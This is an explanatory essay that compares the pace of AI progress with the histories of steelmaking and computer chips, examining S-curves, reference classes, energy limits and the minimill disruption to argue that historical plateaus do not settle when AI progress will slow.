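# Comparing AI progress with steel, computer chips and other industries: what technological history shows about limits

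## The comparison between AI and older industries, and the terms it uses

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often look to the history of other technologies. Steel, aircraft, computer chips and electricity each improved rapidly for a long time, and there are decades of records on each. Some people conclude from these records that AI progress must slow down, because progress in everything else did. Others reply that experts have repeatedly declared the end of certain trends, yet those trends continued.

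Present AI trends are steep, so it matters a great deal whether they last one more year or five. One common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The faster pace multiplies it by 8 to 16 each year.

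### The argument from history

The strongest version of the argument is that AI progress will slow, perhaps soon, because every technology with a long enough record has met diminishing returns, with each further improvement taking more effort than the one before. AI is also a technology, and people build it out of research, machines and money, like the others.

From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* makes the argument most bluntly: "Every single research field in human history has reached diminishing returns." The essay argues against recursive self-improvement, the scenario in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, leading to runaway progress within weeks. It puts the probability of this far below 0.01% on the historical record alone. It also disputes that AI is special because it helps with its own research, arguing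 that microscopes and particle accelerators help with research too, and that companies reinvest their earnings in getting better, yet research fields and companies still level off.

The historical record can't support a probability as low as 0.01%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next case will break a pattern that the previous n cases followed. Reaching 0.01% would take nearly 10,000 research fields, all independent of one another and similar to AI in the respects that matter, and nobody has such a list. The essay's further premise, that AI is nowhere near directing its own research, also looks dated. Williams cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution.

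Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, from October 2025, makes a more moderate version of the argument, that in the real world "every exponential curve eventually flattens." It cites Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, which ran into the problem of getting rid of heat at the atomic scale. It also cites Metcalfe's law, the rule that a network's value grows faster than its membership, which ran out of people to connect. But Axios leaves open how many doublings AI has left. It is easy to accept that AI progress will eventually flatten, as Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* before disputing the date. The claim that it will flatten soon needs a separate premise, that AI has already used up most of its room to improve, and the history of steel or aviation can't establish that.

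Sceptics also disagree about what kind of slowdown to expect. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and so does not expect an explosion. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and neither view is a reason to expect a plateau.

### Who compares AI with steel

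Steel is an obvious example of a mature industry, but it is hard to find anyone who uses it to predict a plateau in AI capability. Zhao's *Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds* instead praises AI as "steel for organizations". Steel frames allowed buildings to rise above six or seven floors, and Zhao, who runs the software company Notion, thinks AI will remove a similar limit on companies now slowed by meetings and paperwork. The essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar* is about who will make money from AI. It compares today's AI companies with U.S. Steel, which lost its position to the cheaper "mini-mills" of firms like Nucor.

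*Moore's Curse*, an IEEE Spectrum column by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, comes closest to making the missing argument. Smil points out that the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by only about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010, and that most of the processes modern life depends on improve by 1.5 to 3% a year. Microchips are the exception, and people who expect everything to improve as quickly will be disappointed. The column does not mention AI, so applying it to AI requires first deciding whether AI progress is more like progress in microchips or in steelmaking.

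Writers who expect AI to slow tend to compare it with vehicles. A 2026 blog post, *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, compares language models with cars, whose record speed rose from 240 to 308 miles per hour through extreme engineering and with very little practical gain. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel asks in *When will language models be good enough?* whether AI will follow the same path as the airliner, which has looked much like a Boeing 747 for about 60 years. Steel is still a useful test of the general argument because it has long records and physicists know its limits well.

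### Five things to compare

"Progress" can mean at least five things, and a comparison is worthless if it takes one of them from steel and another from AI.

| Measure | In steel | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | tonnes made per year | questions answered per day |
| Price | dollars per tonne | dollars per million words |
| Performance | strength of the metal | difficulty of the tasks a model can do |
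| Resource efficiency | energy per tonne | computing needed for a given ability |
| Adoption | share of new buildings with steel frames | share of people or firms using AI |

An industry can improve quickly on one measure and barely change on another. According to IEEE Spectrum, the fuel economy of new American cars nearly tripled between 1973 and 2014, from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon. Travel speed did not rise in the same way. *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* notes that safety and the law limit a car that could do 130 miles per hour to about 65 to 90.

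The same thing happens within AI. Researchers often track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all, explains Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anyone watching only the loss would have seen a plateau between the two models. (The loss has not stalled since, either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.)

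AI test scores flatten as they approach 100%, even if the underlying ability is still improving, because no system can score higher. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading AI tests often reach this point within two years of release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

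The largest gap is between performance and adoption. Computing power grew about ten-billion-fold over several decades, while its effect on society and the economy was much more gradual, according to a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Forecasters expect a similar gap for AI. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116.

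### Exponential growth and S-curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the time it takes to double (the doubling time) stays the same. An S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling that it never passes. The inflection point is the moment when growth per period stops rising and starts to fall. On a logistic curve, this happens at half the ceiling.

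Suppose three quantities start at 10 and at first roughly double every year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow the logistic formula C / (1 + (C/10 − 1) × 2^(−t)), where t is the number of years and C is the ceiling.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 320 | 244 | 319 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 564 | 1,264 |
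| 10 | 10,240 | 912 | 9,290 |

After three years the figures are 80, 75 and 80. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, so a forecaster in year 3 can't tell from the data whether the ceiling is 1,000 or 100,000, or whether there is one at all. Yearly gains on the curve with the low ceiling also keep growing for a while, from about 10 in the first year to 171 in the seventh, when the curve passes its inflection point. Percentage growth shows the slowdown earlier, falling from 98% in the first year to 61% in the sixth and 9% in the tenth.

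The shape of a curve also depends on what one plots. From the New World quotes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that the computing power different tasks require follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve when computing power is measured in doublings. If so, computing power can grow exponentially forever while the share of tasks that computers can do follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle of the bell, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain.

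Forecasters have been wrong using both exponential curves and S-curves. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives an example of each. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many trends, fitted one to internet adoption and got a ceiling of about 72%. The figure in the United States is now around 92%. Adoption is the easiest case for this method because a share of the population cannot exceed 100%. AI capability has no known maximum, so an S-curve fitted to it is even less constrained.

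The long dispute between Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil depends on what counts as one technology. Kurzweil agrees that a single technology follows an S-curve, but holds that its successor starts a new, steeper one, so that the whole sequence grows exponentially. The history of computing offers some support for this view. Carlini (2025) observes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but transistors then removed the problem. A limit on today's language models therefore need not be a limit on AI as a whole, but nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive on time.

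### Reference classes and the two views

Forecasting from history starts with choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. Taking the outside view means basing the forecast on how those past cases turned out, while taking the inside view means basing it on a model of how the new case works.

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, apply both views to AI investment. Their reference class is about 200 technology booms that needed a large physical buildout, including British bicycles in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, so the outside view gives AI a 75% chance of one. They then look at how AI differs from the earlier cases. In past busts, companies built ahead of paying customers, whereas AI infrastructure revenue, by their estimate, covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data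 centres in service. That is a reason to put the chance below 75%, though the historical record doesn't show how far below. A bust in share prices also wouldn't necessarily stop the models from improving.

Forecasts of AI capability depend mostly on the choice of class. If AI is grouped with research fields, the forecast is a slowdown. An equally reasonable choice is the class of past forecasts about AI, which have usually expected too little. Williams recounts that in a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Naam, though a sceptic, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in 2008 whether a technology that does its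 own research belongs with other technologies at all. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, so nobody can yet show which class predicts best.

### Four causes of slowing

Two curves can flatten in the same way for quite different reasons.

A **physical ceiling** is the firmest kind of limit. In Carlini's example, no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon, and physical laws explain why. Carlini knows of no such law for language models and thinks the limits critics have proposed, several of which models have since passed, were assumptions. Carlini still expects some fundamental obstacle but has "no earthly idea what that limitation will be." This position is awkward but reasonable, and it leaves open whether the ceiling is close or very far away.

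**Saturated demand** stops progress in a technology that could still improve. *When will language models be good enough?* gives the example of supersonic airliners. Engineers know how to build them, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing is not worth the extra cost and noise. The equivalent for AI would be customers who no longer want to pay for a better model.

**Falling research productivity** means that each unit of research effort yields less improvement over time. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. The pace of progress is productivity multiplied by effort, so at that rate effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep the pace steady. Progress slows when researchers or budgets can no longer grow that fast, so it matters a lot whether AI systems can supply the effort themselves.

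A **scarce input** can halt progress even when research is going well. For AI, Carlini lists training data, computing power and money. NASA is an example of an industry losing money. Its share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, rose tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four, then fell by half within another five. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected a moon base. Funding and demand can recover, but a physical limit can be overcome only with a different technology.

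Three questions apply to each industry. What did people measure? What set the limit, or kept it away? Could anyone have predicted the limit from physics or economics, or did it become visible only after progress had slowed?

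## Steel: a mature industry and the limits it met

Steel is iron with a little carbon in it, usually less than 2%, and often small amounts of other metals. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, so steelmakers who start from ore have to remove the oxygen and impurities and bring the carbon to the right level, all of which takes a lot of heat. People have smelted iron deliberately since about 1300 BC, but until the 1850s steel cost so much that they used it mainly for blades and tools. A few decades later it was cheap enough for railways and tall buildings.

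Chemists can calculate one of steel's limits, the minimum energy needed to make a tonne. Few industries have a limit that can be stated as a number, but this one would have been a poor guide to most of what happened in the steel industry.

### From charcoal to the electric arc

The oldest iron furnaces, called bloomeries, burned charcoal for heat, and the charcoal's carbon also combined with the oxygen in the ore. A bloomery was too cool to melt iron, so it produced a spongy lump, and smiths hammered the slag out to get wrought iron, which contains hardly any carbon. To make steel, they packed the iron in more charcoal and baked it for days until it had absorbed enough carbon. One kilogram of steel took roughly 15 kg of charcoal to make the iron and another 20 kg to bake it.

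Furnaces grew over time because the heat a furnace produces rises with its volume, while the heat it loses rises only with its surface area. The biggest became hot enough to melt the iron completely. These blast furnaces made pig iron, which contains 3 to 4% carbon and is brittle, so ironmakers had to burn off most of the carbon in a second process. They slowly got better at both steps. *Future Technologies for Energy-Efficient Iron and Steel Making* (De Beer, Worrell and Blok, 1998) estimates that between 1540 and 1760, British ironmakers cut the charcoal needed to make a tonne of pig iron from 5.5 cartloads to 2, and the charcoal needed to refine it from 16 cartloads to 4. That is an improvement of 0.5 to 0.6% a year for more than two centuries.

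Charcoal crumbles under weight, which limited the height of a furnace and so its output. Coke, which is coal baked until it is nearly pure carbon, is much stronger. One British works began smelting with it around 1718, but nobody else followed until the 1750s, because charcoal was cheaper. Then the relative prices changed, and the share of British pig iron made with coke rose from 5% in 1750 to 90% in 1790.

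Refining still needed charcoal until the puddling furnace arrived in the 1780s. It burned coal in a separate chamber, and workers stirred the pig iron by hand while hot gas passed over it and removed the carbon. Puddling made wrought iron in large amounts, but good steel still came from crucibles, closed pots that held 25 to 35 kg each. This process used about seven tonnes of coke per tonne of steel.

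Henry Bessemer's converter, which went into operation in 1860, in theory needed no fuel. Workers blew cold air through molten pig iron. The air burned off the carbon, and the burning carbon kept the metal liquid. In practice steelmakers used about one tonne of coal per tonne of steel, still far less than crucibles did. But the converter could not remove sulphur or phosphorus, nitrogen from the air made the steel brittle over time, and the reaction ran too fast for good control of quality. The Thomas process of 1878 gave the converter a different lining, which let steelmakers use pig iron high in phosphorus.

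The open-hearth furnace of 1864 cost more to build than Bessemer's converter, burned more fuel and took longer. But it could melt pig iron and scrap of any composition, and operators could control the quality of the steel. *Energy Use in the U.S. Steel Industry* (Stubbles, 2000) reports that open-hearth furnaces made over 3.6 billion tons of steel in the United States, more than any other process has. Someone tracking only the fuel or hours needed per tonne would have recorded the furnace as a step backwards.

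Bessemer suggested blowing oxygen instead of air as early as 1856, but steelmakers took 96 years to put the idea into production, mostly because they needed another industry to supply cheap oxygen. Pure oxygen was not available in bulk until about 1950. In early experiments, which blew the oxygen in from below, the heat also destroyed the nozzles. The Austrian company VOEST solved this in 1952 by blowing the oxygen from above through a water-cooled pipe. The resulting basic oxygen furnace refined steel ten times faster than an open hearth and used much less energy. By 1969 the two processes made equal amounts of American steel, and no open hearth has operated in the United States since 1992.

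The electric arc furnace, which melts metal with an electric discharge, dates from about 1900. For decades steelmakers used it only for special grades. It can run entirely on scrap, so it doesn't need a blast furnace or coke oven nearby. It was still improving quickly more than 60 years later. Between 1965 and 1990, the electricity it used per tonne fell from 630 to 350 kilowatt-hours, or 2.3% a year.

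Blast furnace efficiency improved fastest two centuries after the switch to coke. De Beer and colleagues find that coke use per tonne of pig iron fell by almost 2% a year from 1760 to 1800, by 1% a year in the nineteenth century, and by 3.4% a year from 1950 to 1990. If efficiency had followed a single S-curve, the percentage gains would have shrunk steadily. These late gains came from richer and better-prepared ore, hotter air and larger furnaces, none of which was a new principle. A forecaster in 1950 who extrapolated the nineteenth-century rate would have expected furnaces in 1990 to need about 2.7 times as much coke per tonne as they did.

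### Rails, tonnage and nails

*A Survey of Growth* recounts that rails were one of the first large markets for Bessemer steel, which soon replaced puddled iron in most of its uses. *Progress Of Bessemer Steel*, a nineteenth-century British account, gives world output of Bessemer steel as 400,000 tons in 1869 and over 5 million tons at the time of writing. Output had doubled within four years in every steelmaking country except France. Bessemer rails sold for £10 to £18 a ton before 1875, and the account calls the later fall in cost almost as remarkable as the growth in output.

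Prices fell similarly for American buyers. By 1884, when American mills rolled their last iron rails, steel rails cost a third of what iron ones had cost in the 1860s, according to American Heritage. That is a fall of about 5% a year over 20 years, for a rail that also lasted much longer. American prices in general were also falling, so the real decline was smaller.

World steel output kept growing long after steel stopped being a new technology, though at a very uneven pace. The tonnages below come from worldsteel, the industry's international association.

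| Period | World output at start and end (million tonnes) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 189 to 595 | 5.9% |
| 1970–1995 | 595 to 753 | 0.9% |
| 1995–2025 | 753 to 1,849 | 3.0% |

By 1995 this looked like the top of an S-curve, and a curve fitted to the data would have put the ceiling not far above 750 million tonnes. Output has since more than doubled. Demand had levelled off in the rich countries of the OECD, where production had stayed between 320 and 370 million tonnes a year since 1980. But other countries had hardly begun to build with steel, and China in particular then did so on an enormous scale. De Beer and colleagues knew about this potential and still cited a business-as-usual projection of 1,280 million tonnes for 2020. Output in 2025 was 44% above that. The error came from treating level demand among one group of customers as a limit on the whole market,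 or at least from underestimating how fast demand from the next group would grow.

Price is harder to follow over long periods because products change. Comparing the price of a 1926 car with that of a 2026 car mixes cost with quality. Nails avoid most of this problem because they have done the same job for centuries, even as their makers moved from hand forging to machines and from wrought iron to steel. The economist Daniel Sichel has traced nail prices back to 1695. Relative to prices in general, they fell by about 1.5% a year over a long period, and then stopped falling.

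A price that falls 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to halve. Other measures of iron and steel have improved at similar rates. Coke use per tonne of pig iron fell by an average of 1.4% a year between 1760 and 1990, and by Smil's figures the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. These rates are far slower than that of computer chips, whose component counts doubled about every two years, but over 230 years the fall in coke use came to a factor of about 25.

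Nails also show that a price can stop falling for reasons that have little to do with the product's physical limits. A nail's price includes wages, wire, energy, transport and a retailer's margin. Once nail-making is nearly automatic, better machines can save little more, and the price depends on what the other inputs cost. The price of an AI service could likewise stop falling if electricity or chips came to dominate its cost, even while the models kept improving.

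### How the energy ceiling works

The thermodynamic minimum is the least energy a physical or chemical change can require under ideal conditions. In *Theoretical Minimum Energies to Produce Steel for Selected Conditions* (2000), Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues calculated it for several steelmaking routes. For steel from ore, they start with pure iron oxide at room temperature and add up the energy needed to separate the oxygen from the iron, heat the iron to its melting point and melt it. They assume that no heat escapes and the metal goes straight into its final shape. The total is 8.6 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne, or about 2,400 kilowatt-hours. Such calculations are uncertain by only 1 to 3%.

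Fruehan and colleagues then make the conditions more realistic, one assumption at a time. Iron from a blast furnace contains about 5% carbon, which is a fuel, and counting it raises the minimum to 9.8 GJ per tonne. Rock mixed in with the ore also has to melt, which brings the figure to 10.2. Silicon and manganese in the metal and ash in the coke raise it to 10.4, which they treat as the practical minimum. Actual blast furnaces used 13 to 14 GJ per tonne, so reaching the 9.8 GJ minimum would have saved only 25 to 30% of the energy, and reaching the practical minimum 20 to 26%.

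Medieval steelmaking used about 35 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of steel. Charcoal holds about 29.5 GJ per tonne, so each tonne of steel took very roughly 1,000 GJ. By the 1990s, according to de Beer and colleagues, the best ore-based plants needed 19 GJ per tonne for the whole process including hot rolling, less than a fiftieth of the medieval figure. They put the minimum for steel from ore at 6.6 GJ per tonne, so energy use could fall from the 1990s level by at most a factor of three.

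Their minimum is lower than Fruehan's 8.6 GJ mainly because they leave out the energy for heating and melting, which a plant could in principle recover as the steel cools. Both figures are correct, because even a limit set by physics depends on what one counts as part of the process.

The choice of boundary matters even more for the distance to the ceiling. Fruehan and colleagues give these figures for separate steps:

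| Step | Actual use (GJ per tonne) | Practical minimum | Absolute minimum | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid iron from a blast furnace | 13–14 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 25–30% |
| Liquid steel from scrap in an electric arc furnace | 2.1–2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 38–46% |
| Hot rolling | 2.0–2.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Cold rolling | 1.0–1.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 98–99% |

Blast furnaces were close to their limit, but rolling mills were far from theirs. For a whole ore-based plant, de Beer and colleagues calculated a theoretical saving of 65%. Both this figure and the 25 to 30% describe the late 1990s, so someone could cite the lower one to argue that steel had little room left to improve, or the higher one to argue the opposite.

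Newer figures suggest that blast furnaces have hardly become more efficient since. Jamison, Kramer and colleagues' 2015 study for the US Department of Energy, *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities*, compared the American steel industry's energy use in 2010 with the thermodynamic minimum, taking most of its minimums from Fruehan and colleagues. Blast furnaces used 337 trillion British thermal units (Btu) a year against a minimum of 250 trillion, so at most 26% could be saved, about the same share as a decade earlier. The best equipment then available would have saved only 8 trillion Btu of that 87 trillion Btu difference.

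For the whole American industry the gap was much larger. It used 999 trillion Btu, against a minimum of 381 trillion. Existing technology could have closed 240 trillion Btu of that gap, and technology under development another 150 trillion. Jamison and colleagues call the rest "impractical". Mills were running below capacity after the financial crisis, which wastes energy, so the possible savings are somewhat overstated. Jamison and colleagues also describe the industry as relatively mature and say steel companies typically spend less than 1% of sales on research and development. A company has little reason to spend more to improve a blast furnace's efficiency by the last few percent.

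Worldsteel reports that worldwide energy use fell from about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s to 20.95 GJ in 2024, or about 1.5% a year. These figures cover more of the production chain than those for single furnaces, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.6 or 9.8 GJ minimum. Stubbles found almost the same decline in the United States in less time, from around 45 million Btu per ton in 1950 to 18 million in 1998, and forecast that the figure would level off near 14 million. The ceiling argument worked here roughly as its supporters would hope, because an engineer who knew the processes could see that several of them were near their practical limits and could estimate where energy use would level off.

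But Stubbles expected the remaining savings to come mainly from the industry's continuing shift from ore to scrap, rather than from better versions of the same furnaces.

### A different process has a different ceiling

Steelmakers who start with scrap only have to heat and melt it, because its oxygen has already been removed. Fruehan and colleagues calculate that this takes a minimum of 1.3 GJ per tonne, against 8.6 GJ when starting from ore. Switching from ore to scrap therefore lowers the minimum by 85% without any change in the physics.

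Typical arc furnaces used 2.1 to 2.4 GJ per tonne around 2000, about a quarter of the minimum energy needed to make steel from ore. Those figures leave out the energy lost in generating electricity. De Beer and colleagues include the fuel burned at the power station and put the total for a modern arc furnace at about 3.5 GJ per tonne, still well below the minimum for ore. Nobody could have predicted this saving by extrapolating the blast furnace's own improvement curve.

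Fruehan and colleagues caution that scrap has "invested" energy in it. A country that melts more scrap uses less energy this year, but only because an earlier steelmaker already used the larger amount needed to make that steel from ore. The supply of scrap is also limited. Steel in a bridge or a building may not become scrap for decades, so old steel can't meet all of the demand as long as the world uses more steel each year than it did when today's scrap was new. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel* reports that in 2023 the scrap-based route made only 21% of the world's steel, and that scrap was about 30% of the metal used in steelmaking. The IEA's *Breakthrough Agenda Report 2025* still attributes about 70% of world production to blast furnaces and the oxygen furnaces that follow them.

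Changing the fuel saves less energy than switching from ore to scrap, because the oxygen still has to be removed from the ore. Some newer plants remove it with natural gas instead of coke and then melt the iron in an arc furnace. IRENA puts the energy use of this route at about 23 GJ per tonne, only slightly below that of the blast furnace route, although it emits much less carbon dioxide. Hydrogen could cut emissions further, but the IEA estimates that early plants running entirely on hydrogen would cost 50 to 140% more than conventional ones.

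So steel has at least two minimum energy requirements, depending on the process, and a forecaster needed to know which process the industry would use as well as how efficient each could become. Partly by luck, the scrap-based process, which has the lower minimum, was already available when the higher minimum began to limit further savings. But it could supply only as much of the industry's output as the available scrap allowed.

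### Minimills in an industry that seemed finished

In the 1970s American companies began to build minimills, small plants that combined an electric arc furnace for melting scrap, a continuous casting machine and a rolling mill. The older producers ran integrated mills, with their own coke ovens and blast furnaces. Minimills needed far less capital and fewer workers, and many had no union. At first they made only bars, rods and beams, for which high quality mattered less.

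By ordinary standards the American industry was mature by then, and by some measures it had stopped improving. Stubbles notes that yield, the share of raw steel that ends up in products the mill can ship, had not changed for 60 years. Then it rose from about 73% to 95% in two decades. Over the same period, the labour in a ton of shipped steel fell from nine hours to three, and the newest mills needed less than one. Labour per ton thus fell by more than 5% a year, about as fast as rail prices fell during the Bessemer boom a century earlier.

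Minimills were only one reason the industry improved. Most of the rise in yield came from continuous casting, which replaced pouring steel into ingots, letting them cool and reheating them. Integrated mills adopted it widely in the 1980s, often with money and technology from Japanese partners. They also closed their worst plants, under pressure from minimills, imports, energy prices and interest rates of nearly 20%. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker separated some of these influences in a 2015 study of American steel plants between 1963 and 2002, and they too found that the minimill substantially raised the industry's productivity.

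Minimills meanwhile upgraded their furnaces and casting machines and took over the better grades of bars and beams. They could not compete in flat sheet, the most valuable market, until 1989, when the first minimill began casting thin slabs that could go almost directly into the rolling mill. Stubbles expected that minimills would then be able to displace all but the most efficient integrated mills.

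Steel's 60-year standstill ended in a jump, which is awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. People who think mature technologies stay on a plateau have to explain the jump, and people who expect new methods to arrive whenever old ones stall have to explain why it took so long.

### Are open-weight models the new minimills?

*AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares leading AI companies to U.S. Steel, and open-weight models to the minimills. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The comparison is about prices and market share, and in those respects it has some merit.

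Minimills started with cheap products, such as the steel bars inside concrete, and worked their way up to more expensive ones. Cheap open-weight AI models can likewise handle jobs such as sorting customer emails, which the best model on the market would do only slightly better, if at all. Minimills also save money by melting scrap, because someone else has already done the most expensive step, making iron from ore. Developers of open-weight models can save in a similar way by relying on published research or by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. To the extent that they do, their progress depends on others continuing to build stronger models, just as minimills depend on steel that was originally made from ore.

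The comparison between steel and AI is weakest on what customers want. A builder who needs a bar of a given strength gains almost nothing from a stronger one, so once minimill steel met the standard, builders chose on price. Many AI customers have reason to pay more for a better model if it can complete a task that a cheaper one fails at. Leading companies could therefore lose routine work to open-weight models and still charge high prices for the hardest work, as long as there are valuable tasks that only their models can do. Integrated mills had a similarly protected market in flat sheet until 1989.

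Even if the comparison between steel and AI fit perfectly, it would not imply a plateau in AI capability. The rise of minimills hurt the profits of particular steel companies, but it coincided with some of the fastest productivity growth in the industry's modern history, and steel became cheaper to make.

A price war could slow AI progress by leaving companies with too little money to invest. Stubbles describes American steel companies whose profits were too thin to support the investment they needed, mainly because of cheap imports. If open-weight rivals cut the income of the leading AI companies that far, those companies would have less to spend on research and computing power. The steel case doesn't show how likely this is, because that depends on the finances of AI companies. The effect could also be small if governments or investors with other motives continued to pay.

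### What an equivalent calculation for AI would need

Chemists can calculate the least energy a blast furnace needs to make a tonne of iron by measuring how strongly iron binds oxygen and how much heat iron takes to melt. They could therefore find this limit while furnaces were still improving. But it limits only energy per tonne. They could not have predicted from the same chemistry that coke use would fall fastest after 1950, that world output would more than double after 1995, or that labour per ton would drop by two-thirds in 20 years. The energy limit is also a limit on resource efficiency, whereas people who predict that AI will plateau usually mean a limit on performance.

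AI has a limit that resembles the one on steel. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, restricts how many operations an ordinary computer can perform with a given amount of electricity. It does not determine what a model can do with those operations, because a better algorithm can get more ability out of the same amount of computing. We can't work out from chip physics how much better algorithms can get.

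A calculation for capability itself would need a fixed product, a fixed starting material and, above all, a law that connects the two. Fruehan and colleagues could take all three for granted. Pure liquid iron does not change, but researchers replace their AI tests every few years as models reach the top score. AI developers also keep changing their data and training methods. Researchers can fit curves that relate training compute to pretraining loss, but these curves summarize past results, so they are more like the historical record of coke use than like the energy that binds iron to oxygen. Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

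Carlini knows of no such law, but that doesn't prove none exists. Someone may yet derive a limit, perhaps for a particular kind of training.

Making steel from scrap took a fraction of the energy needed to make it from ore, so the energy limit for one process didn't apply to the other. The same could be true of AI training. If someone proved that a model trained only to predict human text can't get past a certain level, that ceiling would apply to that process. Reinforcement learning starts from different material and could have a higher ceiling. It could also have a supply problem, as steelmaking did because there was only so much scrap. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so how far it can go depends partly on how much other valuable work can be checked as easily.

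## Moore's law: the usual reference trend for computing

A computer chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that holds many electronic components, mostly tiny switches called transistors, and the wiring between them. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the largest chips now have more than 100 billion. Moore's law describes this growth as a doubling about every two years, or about 41% a year.

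In arguments about AI, people cite Moore's law both as proof that exponential growth can last for half a century and as proof that it ends. Both sides have a point, because chips improved in several ways at once for decades, and some of those improvements stopped long before others.

### A forecast from five data points

Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. His *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a four-page magazine article, is mostly about cost. The silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold two components or twenty, so adding components to a nearly empty chip lowers the cost of each one. But more components also mean more chances of a defect, and a single defect can ruin the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number between nearly empty and crowded.

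As a simplified example, suppose a chip costs $1 to make, each component has a 2% chance of being faulty, and one fault ruins the whole chip. With 10 components, 82% of the chips work, and each working component costs about 12 cents. With 50 components, only 36% of the chips work, but the cost per working component falls to 5.5 cents. With 200, fewer than 2% work and the cost rises to 28 cents. The cost per component is therefore lowest at about 50 components. If engineers then cut the fault rate to 0.1%, the best number rises to about 1,000, and the lowest cost per component falls to a twentieth of what it was.

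In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest for chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level. The evidence for this trend was thin. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, the first of which was a single transistor. The line showed the number of components doubling every year, and Moore extended it for another decade to get 65,000 components by 1975.

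Moore also checked for obstacles. At the spacing that factories could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch. Heat would not be a problem either, because smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Moore, a chemist by training, noted that making every component work was not subject to anything like the thermodynamic limits on chemical reactions. Chipmakers therefore needed only engineering work to solve that particular problem, whereas steelmakers faced a thermodynamic limit.

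By 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's updated chart had about 32,000 components. Moore had extrapolated ten doublings, and his forecast was one doubling too high.

### Where the gains came from

Moore then worked out what had produced the growth, and described the exercise 20 years later in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). Chips had become larger because factories had fewer defects, and the lines and gaps on them had become finer. These two changes explained about 60% of the growth, though Moore rounded the figure to half. The rest came from "cleverness", which mainly meant removing the unused space between components.

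Clever design would soon be unable to fit more components on a chip. The 32,000-component chip was a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), whose active areas lie side by side with no space left to remove. Further growth could come only from larger chips and finer lines, so Moore expected it to slow to a doubling every two years.

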